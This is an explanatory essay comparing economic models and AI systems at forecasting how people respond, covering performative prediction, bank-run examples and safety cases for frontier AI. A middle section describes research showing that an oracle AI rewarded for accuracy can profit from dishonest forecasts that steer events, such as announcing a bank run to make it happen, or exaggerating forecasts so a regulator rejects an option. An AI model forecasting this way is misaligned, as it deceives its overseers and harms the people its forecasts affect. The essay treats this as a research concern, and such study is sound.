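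Andrews and colleagues illustrate the reason with a small example. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory uses that value to estimate how averse they are to risk. For a new lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, it then predicts a sensible value of just under $11. A decision tree trained only on the first lottery predicts $3 again, although the new one can't pay less than $10.

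Rigidity alone does not explain why the economic models won. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted prospect theory to randomly generated values for two-prize lotteries. The theory scored 0.28 on a scale from 0, where a model can fit anything, to 1, where it fits no better than a simple baseline. So prospect theory can fit many patterns that people might never show. Its advantage is that the same few parameters apply to every lottery, so answers about some lotteries are informative about all the others.

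Broader training data can partly replace this kind of structure. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes. When the random forest was trained on one of these groups, its error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times for training on any other group. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap. These results help the case for general-purpose models, whose training covers far more situations than any experiment.

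### A subsidy in Morocco

Gechter and colleagues judged methods by the decisions they recommended, because an inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right decision. The task was to choose which Moroccan children should receive a school subsidy, using the results of the Mexican experiment and data on Moroccan families without a subsidy. They then scored each recommendation with the results of a randomised experiment in Morocco.

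They valued an extra year of school at about $1,000. A grant of $90 a year for a six-year-old was therefore worth paying only if it raised the child's chance of enrolment by at least about 9 percentage points. Most young children were already enrolled, so paying the grant for them did little to raise enrolment.

The simplest method applied the effects measured in Mexico for each age and sex to Morocco. The resulting recommendation was to pay for 13 percent of the children. Compared with paying for all of them, this lowered enrolment by 3.5 percentage points but saved enough money to raise the net benefit by the equivalent of 6.5 points of enrolment.

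A random forest that used many more characteristics of the children and their households did worse. Following it meant paying for more children, and the extra cost exceeded the extra benefit. Gechter and his co-authors suspect "contextual overfitting", meaning the algorithm fitted quirks of the Mexican programme that didn't carry over to Morocco.

The two structural models performed very differently. One combined the budget equation above with a flexible statistical estimate of how enrolment varies with income and wages. It overestimated the subsidy's effects and did only slightly better than paying for everyone. The other assumed that families plan ahead until a child is 18, and its net benefit was statistically indistinguishable from that of the simplest method.

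The study's results are less favourable to structural models than Liang's summary, which says they gave better recommendations than black-box methods. A simple extrapolation with no theory of behaviour did as well as the better structural model, and the other structural model did badly. The better one also recommended the subsidy for almost nobody. Never paying it would have scored about the same, so the score is weak evidence that the model predicted the subsidy's effects well. Gechter and his co-authors call the results preliminary because they had data for seven programmes but the results cover only one pair of countries.

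Najy Benhassine and colleagues, who ran the Moroccan experiment, found large gains in school participation even when the grant had no attendance condition and the government merely labelled it as support for education. They thought a likely reason was that the programme persuaded parents that education was worthwhile. Both structural models leave out this influence and treat the grant only as money.

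### Where explicit forecasts went wrong

Economists call a model misspecified if its equations omit or misdescribe something that matters. More data of the same kind make its parameter estimates more precise but don't correct the equations.

The financial crisis of 2008 exposed a large omission in the standard structural models of the time, like the three-equation New Keynesian model, which had no banking sector that could fail. They therefore couldn't represent mortgage losses cutting off lending to the rest of the economy, and could include a panic only as an unexplained shock. In October 2007, most of the Federal Reserve's policymakers projected that unemployment would be 4.8 or 4.9 percent at the end of 2008 and about the same a year later. It was 6.9 percent at the end of 2008 and 9.9 percent a year later. The projections combined judgement with several models, so the error can't be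 attributed to any one of them.

The crisis doesn't show that a less structured model would have done better. Most private forecasters missed the recession too, and statistical models trained on the calm decades before it had almost no similar events in their data.

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected about 550,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if there were no further interventions and people's behaviour did not change. Neither condition held, as international aid expanded and communities changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. By late January, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together had reported about 22,000 cases.

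Small changes in behaviour have large effects when cases grow exponentially. The CDC estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 120 days of the projection, doubling every 20 days multiplies the number of cases by 64, while doubling every 40 days multiplies it by 8.

The CDC presented its figure as a scenario, not as the most likely outcome. In another of its scenarios, the epidemic was nearly over by January because about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or otherwise unlikely to infect others. Both scenarios may have been reasonable given their assumptions. But the model took behaviour as an input, so it did not help answer the social question of which scenario was more likely.

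When plenty of data are available, researchers can measure how much a model misses. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which compares the model's error with that of a naive baseline and with the lowest error achievable from the same information:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{error}_{\text{model}}}{\text{error}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

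If the baseline's error is 10, the best achievable error is 6 and the model's error is 7, the model is 75 percent complete. Researchers often use a flexible algorithm to estimate the best achievable error. By this standard, economic models are nearly complete at predicting how people value simple lotteries and how often they cooperate, on average, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The models do much worse at predicting how people value lotteries with unknown probabilities and what first moves they make in unfamiliar games.

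In a study that Liang describes, a well-known model of how people learn in repeated games was only about 30 percent complete. The researchers examined what a more accurate algorithm relied on and found that players sorted their possible moves into two classes and avoided repeating moves from the same class. After the researchers added this pattern to the explicit model, it matched the best algorithm. A misspecified model can therefore be repaired, but in this case the researchers needed a learned model to find the fault.

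### Which forecasts become well known

Successful forecasts are more likely to become famous, so the best-known cases may make explicit models look more accurate than they are. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2005) compared forecast and actual demand for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Forecasts were too high for nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106 percent. BART's official forecast was too high by about 140 percent, which made it more typical than McFadden's. Some of these errors may come from pressure to win approval for projects rather than from faults in the models.

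Hindsight can also improve a published result. Todd and Wolpin kept the outcomes of subsidised families out of their estimation, but they developed their model after other researchers had reported that the programme worked. A modeller who knows the result can revise assumptions until the predictions look right, even without intending to. Pathak and Shi fixed their forecasts in advance, so their results are more trustworthy, though also less impressive.

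Test results also depend on which cases are chosen. Liang describes an experiment she ran with Drew Fudenberg on a simple model of how people play games, which had predicted existing laboratory data very well. They trained an algorithm to find games in which the model was likely to fail, then recruited people to play them. The model predicted their behaviour poorly. Its earlier success had depended partly on which games experimenters had chosen to study.

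The comparisons with random forests don't settle how explicit models would do against language models. A random forest learns only from the numbers in its training data. A language model was probably also trained on text about prospect theory, PROGRESA and many other subsidies, so it may be able to relate a new lottery or grant to ones described in that text. If the random forests failed because their training covered too few cases, a language model should fail less often, though how much less is unknown.

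No published study seems to have directly compared a language model with a structural model on the same real policy change. Vivalt tested language models on real interventions but compared them with simple averages, while Andrews, Gechter and their co-authors tested economic models against older learning algorithms. Explicit models have predicted real changes well enough to be serious competitors to language models, but their record doesn't establish that they would predict better.

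## What happens when people react to the prediction itself?

In most of those tests, the people concerned had little reason to react to the forecast. For example, an economist's forecast that 6.3 percent of trips will be by rail gives nobody a reason to take the train. But if a regulator announces that 30 percent of a bank's deposits will leave by Tuesday, some depositors who had planned to keep their money there will withdraw it on Monday. A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction.

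Predictions that people react to are a particular problem for a model that has learned from text. Text written before a system existed can describe how people reacted to opinion polls, economists' forecasts and rumours, but not how they reacted to that system's forecasts. The reaction depends on who reads the forecast and how much they trust its source, and nobody knows either for a new system. The Lucas critique concerns how people react to a new policy, whereas a published forecast can change behaviour even if the policy stays the same.

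### Prophecies that make themselves true

The standard account is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948). In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He thought this was found only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops the prophecy from coming true.

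Merton also warned that whoever made the prediction will cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along. A record of the Last National Bank would show a rumour of insolvency followed by a failure, just like the record of a bank that really was insolvent. A model trained on such records could learn to treat rumours of insolvency as reliable.

Merton's main example was racial exclusion in American trade unions. White members kept Black workers out on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Many of those workers, jobless after the First World War and barred from the unions, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the belief. He reports that such strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Even a large amount of data from before the unions changed their policy would have supported the false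 belief.

Predictions in hospitals can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. Other models predict which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff give those patients extra care, which keeps some of them well and makes a useful prediction look wrong. Accuracy measured after the event is therefore a poor guide to the quality of either kind of model.

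### When a public forecast can still come true

Merton's argument raised the possibility that no forecast could be correct once the people it described had read it. Two papers from 1954 argued that a correct forecast can exist even then. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered the price of a commodity whose producers respond to the forecast. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

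Both papers look for a fixed-point forecast, which is a forecast that comes true after it is published and people react to it. For the bank, each forecast from 0 to 100 percent would lead people to withdraw some share of deposits. That share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100. If a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in withdrawals, the forecast and the actual share must be equal for at least one forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

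The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but doesn't give a way to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If half the public ignores the forecast, a different one will be correct.

Critics have also disputed the assumptions of Simon's proof, as in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), subtitled "A refutation". One difficulty is that the number of people who react must be a whole number. With 50 depositors, the share who withdraw moves in steps of 2 percentage points and may jump past the forecast without equalling it. With 50,000 depositors the steps hardly matter, unless many people react at the same threshold. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a more general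 limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera adds that the difficulty depends on whether people copy each other. He calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In his model, if a group contains enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how much people will believe it. Among trackers, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, but only if people believe it. The main obstacle for the bank regulator is therefore credibility, and historical text contains little about the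 credibility of a new AI system.

### A published forecast of withdrawals

Suppose the share of deposits that leaves the bank depends on the published forecast p as follows:

$$f(p)=0.05+0.6\,p$$

If the regulator publishes nothing, 5 percent of deposits leave. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.6 points. A model trained on periods when nobody published a forecast will predict 5 percent, which is correct as long as the regulator keeps it private. If the regulator publishes it, 8 percent leave. The developers can retrain the model on the new outcome and publish again:

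| Round | Published forecast | Share that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The forecasts approach 12.5 percent, the only forecast that comes true, since 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.125. Someone who knew the equation could have published 12.5 percent in the first round. The retrained model reaches that figure without a theory of depositors, but each round requires another rumour and outflow, and depositors must react the same way every time. After seeing several forecasts that were too low, they might stop believing them.

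The correct public forecast also does harm. When the regulator publishes it, two and a half times as much money leaves as when it says nothing. Whether to publish is a policy decision that forecast accuracy doesn't settle.

Now suppose that depositors stay calm until the forecast reaches a threshold:

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}0.05 & \text{if } p<0.3\\ 0.90 & \text{if } p\ge 0.3\end{cases}$$

Forecasts of 5 percent and 90 percent both come true with zero error, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them. But the bank survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The forecasts resemble the two self-consistent outcomes in the Diamond–Dybvig theory of bank runs, except that here the forecast determines which outcome happens.

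Retraining doesn't help with the choice either. A model that first predicts a 5 percent outflow will keep predicting it, and nothing in its data shows that the threshold exists. If the model instead starts at 35 percent, perhaps because reporters write more about panics than about quiet weeks, its prediction causes a 90 percent outflow. Its developers then retrain it to predict 90 percent, and its predictions are correct from then on.

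Reactions to a forecast can also make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast is that 30 percent or more of depositors will leave, and only 5 percent then leave. If the forecast is lower, the government offers no guarantee and 90 percent leave. The most useful forecast is then one of 30 percent or more, even though it turns out to be false, because it prompts the guarantee that keeps most depositors from leaving.

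### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought these ideas into machine learning. In ordinary training, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and his co-authors replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that arise after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In the withdrawal example, θ is the forecast p and the map is f(p). They judge a model by its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, which they call performative risk:

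$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\;\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error, on a data point Z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

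When a forecast affects the outcome, a stable forecast may not have the lowest error. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because it makes the chance exactly 75 percent. But a forecast of about 83 percent, which makes the chance about 77 percent, has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188). Exaggerating moves the forecast away from the true chance but also makes the coin more predictable, and for a small exaggeration the second effect changes the error more.

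Stability is also easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can test for stability using only the data the deployed model produced. Showing that a model is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model:

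$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error both equal 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the first withdrawal example ε is 0.6, so the condition holds and the forecast's distance from 12.5 percent is multiplied by 0.6 each round, as in the table.

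If each one-point increase in the forecast raised withdrawals by 1.2 points, the condition would fail, and repeated retraining from a forecast of 5 percent would raise the forecast until everyone withdrew. The threshold example also fails the condition, because raising the forecast from just under 30 percent to 30 percent changes the outcome by 85 points. Perdomo and his co-authors show that when the condition fails, retraining can alternate forever between two wrong forecasts.

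To test its theory of predictions that influence outcomes, "Performative Prediction" needed an explicit model of how people react. It combined real data on borrowers with an assumed rule for how loan applicants change features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score from the bank's classifier. The basic theory also assumes that people respond to a model the same way however often they have seen it, so it does not cover depositors who lose trust over time.

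Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who have data on only a sample of the people who will see the predictions. In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that make the predictions come true while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false, so a model that did well in a pilot fails on release. The paper derives guarantees that limit how large that failure can be, and illustrates them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training changes who finds work. The more people are given training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee about how well the model will do across the country. Rodemann and colleagues also found that retraining on a sample that has already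 reacted can improve the guarantee.

The other paper deals with outside events. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that part of the data responds to the model and the rest changes for unrelated reasons:

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t$$

P is the part that the model doesn't affect, and α is its weight at time t. A larger outside part makes retraining more stable, because the condition on sensitivity becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β) when the weight is constant. If half of the bank's deposits belong to people who never see the forecast, each point in it adds only 0.3 points of withdrawals overall. But changes in the outside part can now move the correct forecast. If 5 percent of the deposits held by people who never see the forecast would leave in a normal week, the correct forecast is about 7 percent. If bad news raises that 5 percent to 25 percent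 overnight, the correct forecast rises to about 21 percent. A model retrained on last week's withdrawals won't reflect the change. Lee and Zrnic prove that the extra error from retraining depends on how far the stable forecast moves over time, so retraining works for slow drift but does badly after sudden shocks.

### When rewarding accuracy rewards steering

The coin example raises a concern for AI alignment. Some researchers have proposed "oracle" AI systems, which make forecasts but don't pursue goals in the world, as a safer alternative to systems that act. An obvious way to train an oracle is to reward accurate forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether this reward makes an oracle honest when its forecasts affect events.

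They studied strictly proper scoring rules. When a forecaster's report doesn't change the outcome, these rules give it the best expected score only for reporting its true beliefs. Squared error and the log loss used to train language models are examples. If the report does change the outcome, the forecaster can improve its score either by predicting the outcome more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post about the same work, attributes the dishonesty to the presence of both incentives under a rule designed for only one.

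In the first withdrawal example, suppose the developers score the forecast against each depositor's decision, treating the forecast as the probability that the depositor withdraws. The average squared error is then

$$f(p)\,(1-p)^2+\big(1-f(p)\big)\,p^2$$

The honest forecast of 12.5 percent has an average error of 0.109. A forecast of zero has an average error of 0.05, the lowest of any forecast, even though 5 percent of depositors then leave. The regulator might welcome a forecast of zero because fewer people withdraw, but it earns the highest reward because it makes depositors more predictable. The same reward could therefore encourage a forecast that causes a panic, if the panic were predictable.

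Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a bank run, and the actual probability becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. The average squared error for these and two other forecasts is as follows:

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
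| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast that a run is certain gets the best score. An AI that optimized only for expected score, and could predict how readers would react, would announce the run and make it very likely, even if it had no aim of harming the bank.

Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that this incentive can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there is some weak reaction to forecasts under which a forecast that doesn't match the resulting probabilities scores better than the only one that does. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome zero probability. With squared error, if each percentage point of forecast probability adds half a point to the actual probability,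 the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 25 points. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average distance between forecast and actual probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by 7 points and understating another's by 7.

For a question with two answers, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. Such a rule must penalize the same small error far more at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially with the accuracy required. An AI trained with the rule might neglect errors at probabilities where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can completely remove the incentive to forecast dishonestly.

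These results describe a forecaster that knows the reaction function and chooses its report to maximise its score. Ordinary training on existing text doesn't create that incentive, because a prediction about a finished document can't change the next word. The incentive could arise if developers trained a model on events that followed the publication of its own forecasts.

Even then, the training method makes a difference. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes training in which each update moves the forecast towards what happened, ignoring that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome. The retraining in the first withdrawal table works this way and approaches the honest 12.5 percent. The method removes the reward for steering but doesn't ensure a good fixed point. In the threshold example, the starting forecast still determines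 whether there is a run.

Another proposal is to have the oracle predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. In the withdrawal example, it would answer 5 percent, which is useful to a regulator who keeps it private but wrong as a public forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between several predictors. Each would gain only by doing better than its rivals, so making the outcome easier for everyone to predict would bring no advantage.

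That paper is mainly about forecasts used to choose between actions, which is closer to the regulator's original question. Suppose an AI forecasts withdrawals both with and without a limit, and the regulator chooses the option with the smaller outflow. The forecast for the rejected option is never tested. If withdrawals are harder to predict under a limit, the AI could exaggerate them so that the regulator rejects the limit and scores the AI only on its forecast without one. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, earlier work showed that a single forecaster will report honestly if the regulator sometimes chooses at random and every option has some chance of being chosen. In a real panic, the regulator would then occasionally have to impose a policy it believes is worse.

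### What each kind of model can do about feedback

An explicit model can include the published forecast as a variable, as the logistic rule for withdrawals did with the announcement of a limit. Before publishing anything, the modeller can then solve for a forecast that will come true once people react to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about any distribution map that developers know well enough to simulate, because they can then retrain as often as they like without involving real people. A reader can also see whether the model has more than one solution and, if so, ask the regulator which outcome to aim for.

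The accuracy of the forecast depends on the assumed reaction. A modeller might correctly assume a straight line starting at 5 percent but not know that its slope is 0.6. With an assumed slope of 0.4, the modeller publishes a forecast of 8.3 percent and 10 percent of deposits leave. The error is 1.7 points, compared with 3 points when the feedback was ignored. With an assumed slope of 0.8, the modeller publishes 25 percent and 20 percent leave. The error is 5 points, so modelling the feedback has made the forecast worse than ignoring it and has increased the outflow. If the true reaction has a threshold, a straight line also misses the possibility of a run.

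With a language model, nobody has to assume that withdrawals rise in a straight line with the forecast. The model's training data probably includes accounts of bank runs, bandwagon effects and self-fulfilling prophecies, and a prompt can state that depositors will see the forecast. The regulator's staff could ask what share of deposits would leave after a published forecast of 5 percent, then 10, 20 and 40 percent, and look for a forecast that matches the model's answer. The answers might reveal a threshold that a modeller had overlooked. But they are based on how people reacted to other forecasters. If the simulated depositors react half as strongly as real ones, the staff will publish a forecast of about 7.1 percent, and 9.3 percent of deposits will leave.

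The experiments described so far give little indication of how well language models would do this, because the models predicted the results of studies whose participants had not seen the forecasts. High scores in those experiments are evidence about private forecasts, and the example with a slope of 0.6 shows that a perfect private forecast can be wrong as soon as it is public.

Live experiments can supply the missing data for either kind of model. Lee and Zrnic analyse methods that make small, deliberate changes to the deployed model to measure how people respond. If outside conditions are steady and the performative risk is bowl-shaped, the total extra error grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra error per round falls.

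In the withdrawal example, two published forecasts would be enough to find the correct one if the reaction were exactly linear and nothing else changed. After a forecast of 10 percent, 11 percent of deposits leave, and after 14 percent, 13.4 percent leave. The regulator can calculate the slope of 0.6 and the correct forecast of 12.5 percent from these results. Without the assumption of a straight line, the regulator could infer little from two results about the reaction to any other forecast.

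For a bank with $10 billion in deposits, the higher forecast causes depositors to withdraw an extra $240 million. The regulator would also have published at least one forecast it had reason to think was wrong. Depositors who discovered this might trust the next forecast less, which would change the reaction the regulator was trying to measure. If depositors reacted only to forecasts of 30 percent or more, trials at 10 and 14 percent would show no reaction, and the regulator could find the threshold only by risking a run.

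Researchers could collect data more cheaply with a survey. They could randomly show people different forecasts from a named AI system and ask whether they would withdraw their money, much as the study of panic withdrawals did with a reassuring email. This would measure people's stated reactions to the system itself before anyone relied on it.

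## What does a safety case need from a model of social responses?

A survey that showed people different forecasts would give the regulator evidence about an AI adviser, but someone would still have to decide whether that evidence justifies relying on the adviser. A safety case gives the reasoning for such a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the aim as showing that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context, which does not require zero risk.

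A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a reactor will shut down safely if it loses power. The evidence might be test results, operating records or expert judgements. The case also needs an argument that the evidence is enough, which usually divides the claim into smaller claims that reviewers can check separately. If the main claim needs four independent sub-claims, each 95 percent likely, the probability that all four are true is only 81 percent. If three are 99 percent likely and the fourth is a 70 percent guess about public behaviour, that probability falls to 68 percent, and further engineering tests will barely raise it.

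The argument also has to state where the system ends and which conditions the argument covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world that the designer mostly controls, treat everything else as the environment, and claim safety only under stated environmental conditions. Depositors are part of a bank adviser's environment, but its advice can change how they behave, whereas a reactor's coolant doesn't react to news about the reactor.

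Many safety cases depend on what people will do. A developer may argue that safeguards will make misusers give up, that operators will notice an alarm, that the public won't panic, or that institutions will react in time. Each of these arguments contains a model of social response, even if the developer states it only as an expectation.

### Whether misusers give up

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) contains a full model of this kind. Its hypothetical developer uses safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans to guard against misuse of an AI assistant that could help people do serious harm. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a chosen threshold.

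Safeguards slow misuse but rarely make it impossible. The developer can measure the delay by paying a "red team" to try to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues use an explicit model, which they call an uplift model, to find out whether the delay is long enough to discourage misusers. Experts estimate how many people will attempt misuse each year, how long they will keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time and how much harm a success would do. The model combines these estimates with tests of the assistant's abilities and the red team's results to calculate the expected yearly harm with the assistant minus the expected yearly harm without it.

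In a hypothetical example, the safeguards add 100 hours of work, and the experts think one in ten people attempting misuse would persist that long. If the true share is three in ten, about three times as many people get past the safeguards as the experts expected, even though the red team measured the delay correctly.

Clymer and colleagues list several pieces of evidence that the red team fairly represents real misusers, including its members' skills, pay and resources. For the uplift model's assumptions and parameters, they list only "expert assessment". The prediction of how people respond is therefore among the least tested parts of the safety case.

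According to the paper, the model rests on six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning that the developer can choose values that overstate the risk. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts per year, so misusers neither give one another ideas nor become discouraged by others' failures. A simulation of what would happen if all the safeguards suddenly failed also assumes that news of the failure doesn't change how many people try. That is doubtful, because publicity about an easy method could attract more people. The developer could allow for this by assuming more attempts, but would need some idea of how many more.

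The same simulation tests whether the developer would react in time. In one example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards fail, so a developer who responds within a month has time to restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and accept that their approach doesn't suit harms that happen quickly, which would include a bank run as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's.

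They describe the whole as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that very conservative estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. The uplift model connects a measured delay to a claim about harm in a way that others can dispute. It doesn't need to be the best available forecaster to do this, but if the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details, a poor forecast of human persistence can make the whole case fail.

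### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety cases for an earlier stage, while a model is still learning. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

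The technical guidelines cover training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must also look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Senior leaders answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

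These guidelines cover social response mainly as the behaviour of OpenAI's own staff. For instance, an urgent alert goes to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges it by a deadline. The safety case therefore needs no forecast of how often a tired engineer will miss an alert, though it still needs evidence that the monitoring will raise one. The safety case also assumes that executives will use their vetoes even when a delay is expensive.

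The guidelines don't call for a forecast of how the public or outside institutions would respond to an AI system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The protections it describes, such as sandboxes and monitoring, are aimed at what the model does. An AI bank adviser could stay within its permissions and still start a bank run by giving honest but bad advice.

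Some critics doubt that safety cases will stop dangerous systems. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects commercial pressure to lead to "unprincipled judgements" that let companies continue with a stamp of approval. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of known risks. A list of expected public reactions would have the same weakness, because the dangerous reaction may be one nobody thought to include.

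### The withdrawal limit argued twice

Suppose the AI adviser recommends announcing a withdrawal limit, and the regulator's staff must justify following the advice. They have decided the bank can cope if up to 25 percent of depositors try to withdraw on Monday. The figures below are invented.

With an explicit model, the argument could read:

- Claim: after the announcement, no more than 25 percent of depositors will try to withdraw on Monday.
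- Argument: in a simplified version of the earlier logistic rule, z is −2 without the announcement, which gives each depositor a 12 percent chance of withdrawing. The announcement adds k to z, and if k is 0.5, the chance rises to 18 percent.
- Evidence: the bank's records from the past week support the −2. Economists estimated k from three earlier limits in other countries, and consider any value from −0.2 to 1.2 plausible.
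- Conditions: the bank's losses are no larger than it has reported, and no other bank announces a limit over the weekend.

With a language model's forecast, it could read:

- Claim: after the announcement, no more than 25 percent of depositors will try to withdraw on Monday.
- Argument: the model forecasts 15 percent, with an 80 percent range of 9 to 24 percent, and its ranges have been reliable in the past.
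- Evidence: in 200 experiments that finished after its training, the model's 80 percent ranges contained the result in 160.
- Conditions: this case resembles those experiments, the prompt includes every important fact, and the developer hasn't changed the model since the test.

A reviewer can challenge both arguments, but on different points:

| Point of challenge | Explicit model | Language model's forecast |
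|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Insured and uninsured depositors react to the announcement in the same way | A panic resembles the experiments, and the model fills in unstated facts correctly |
| Parameter sources | Three limits abroad, and the method that separated their effects from those of the crises | No separate parameter for fear of a limit, and training text that outsiders usually can't inspect |
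| Sensitivity | The claim fails if k is above 0.9 | The staff can reword the prompt or change a fact, but must test each change |
| Conditions of validity | The reviewer can ask about the bank's losses and other banks' plans | The reviewer must judge how similar the case is to the tests |
| Who answers for an error | The economists who estimated k and the official who accepted it | Possibly the developer, the staff who wrote the prompt or the official |

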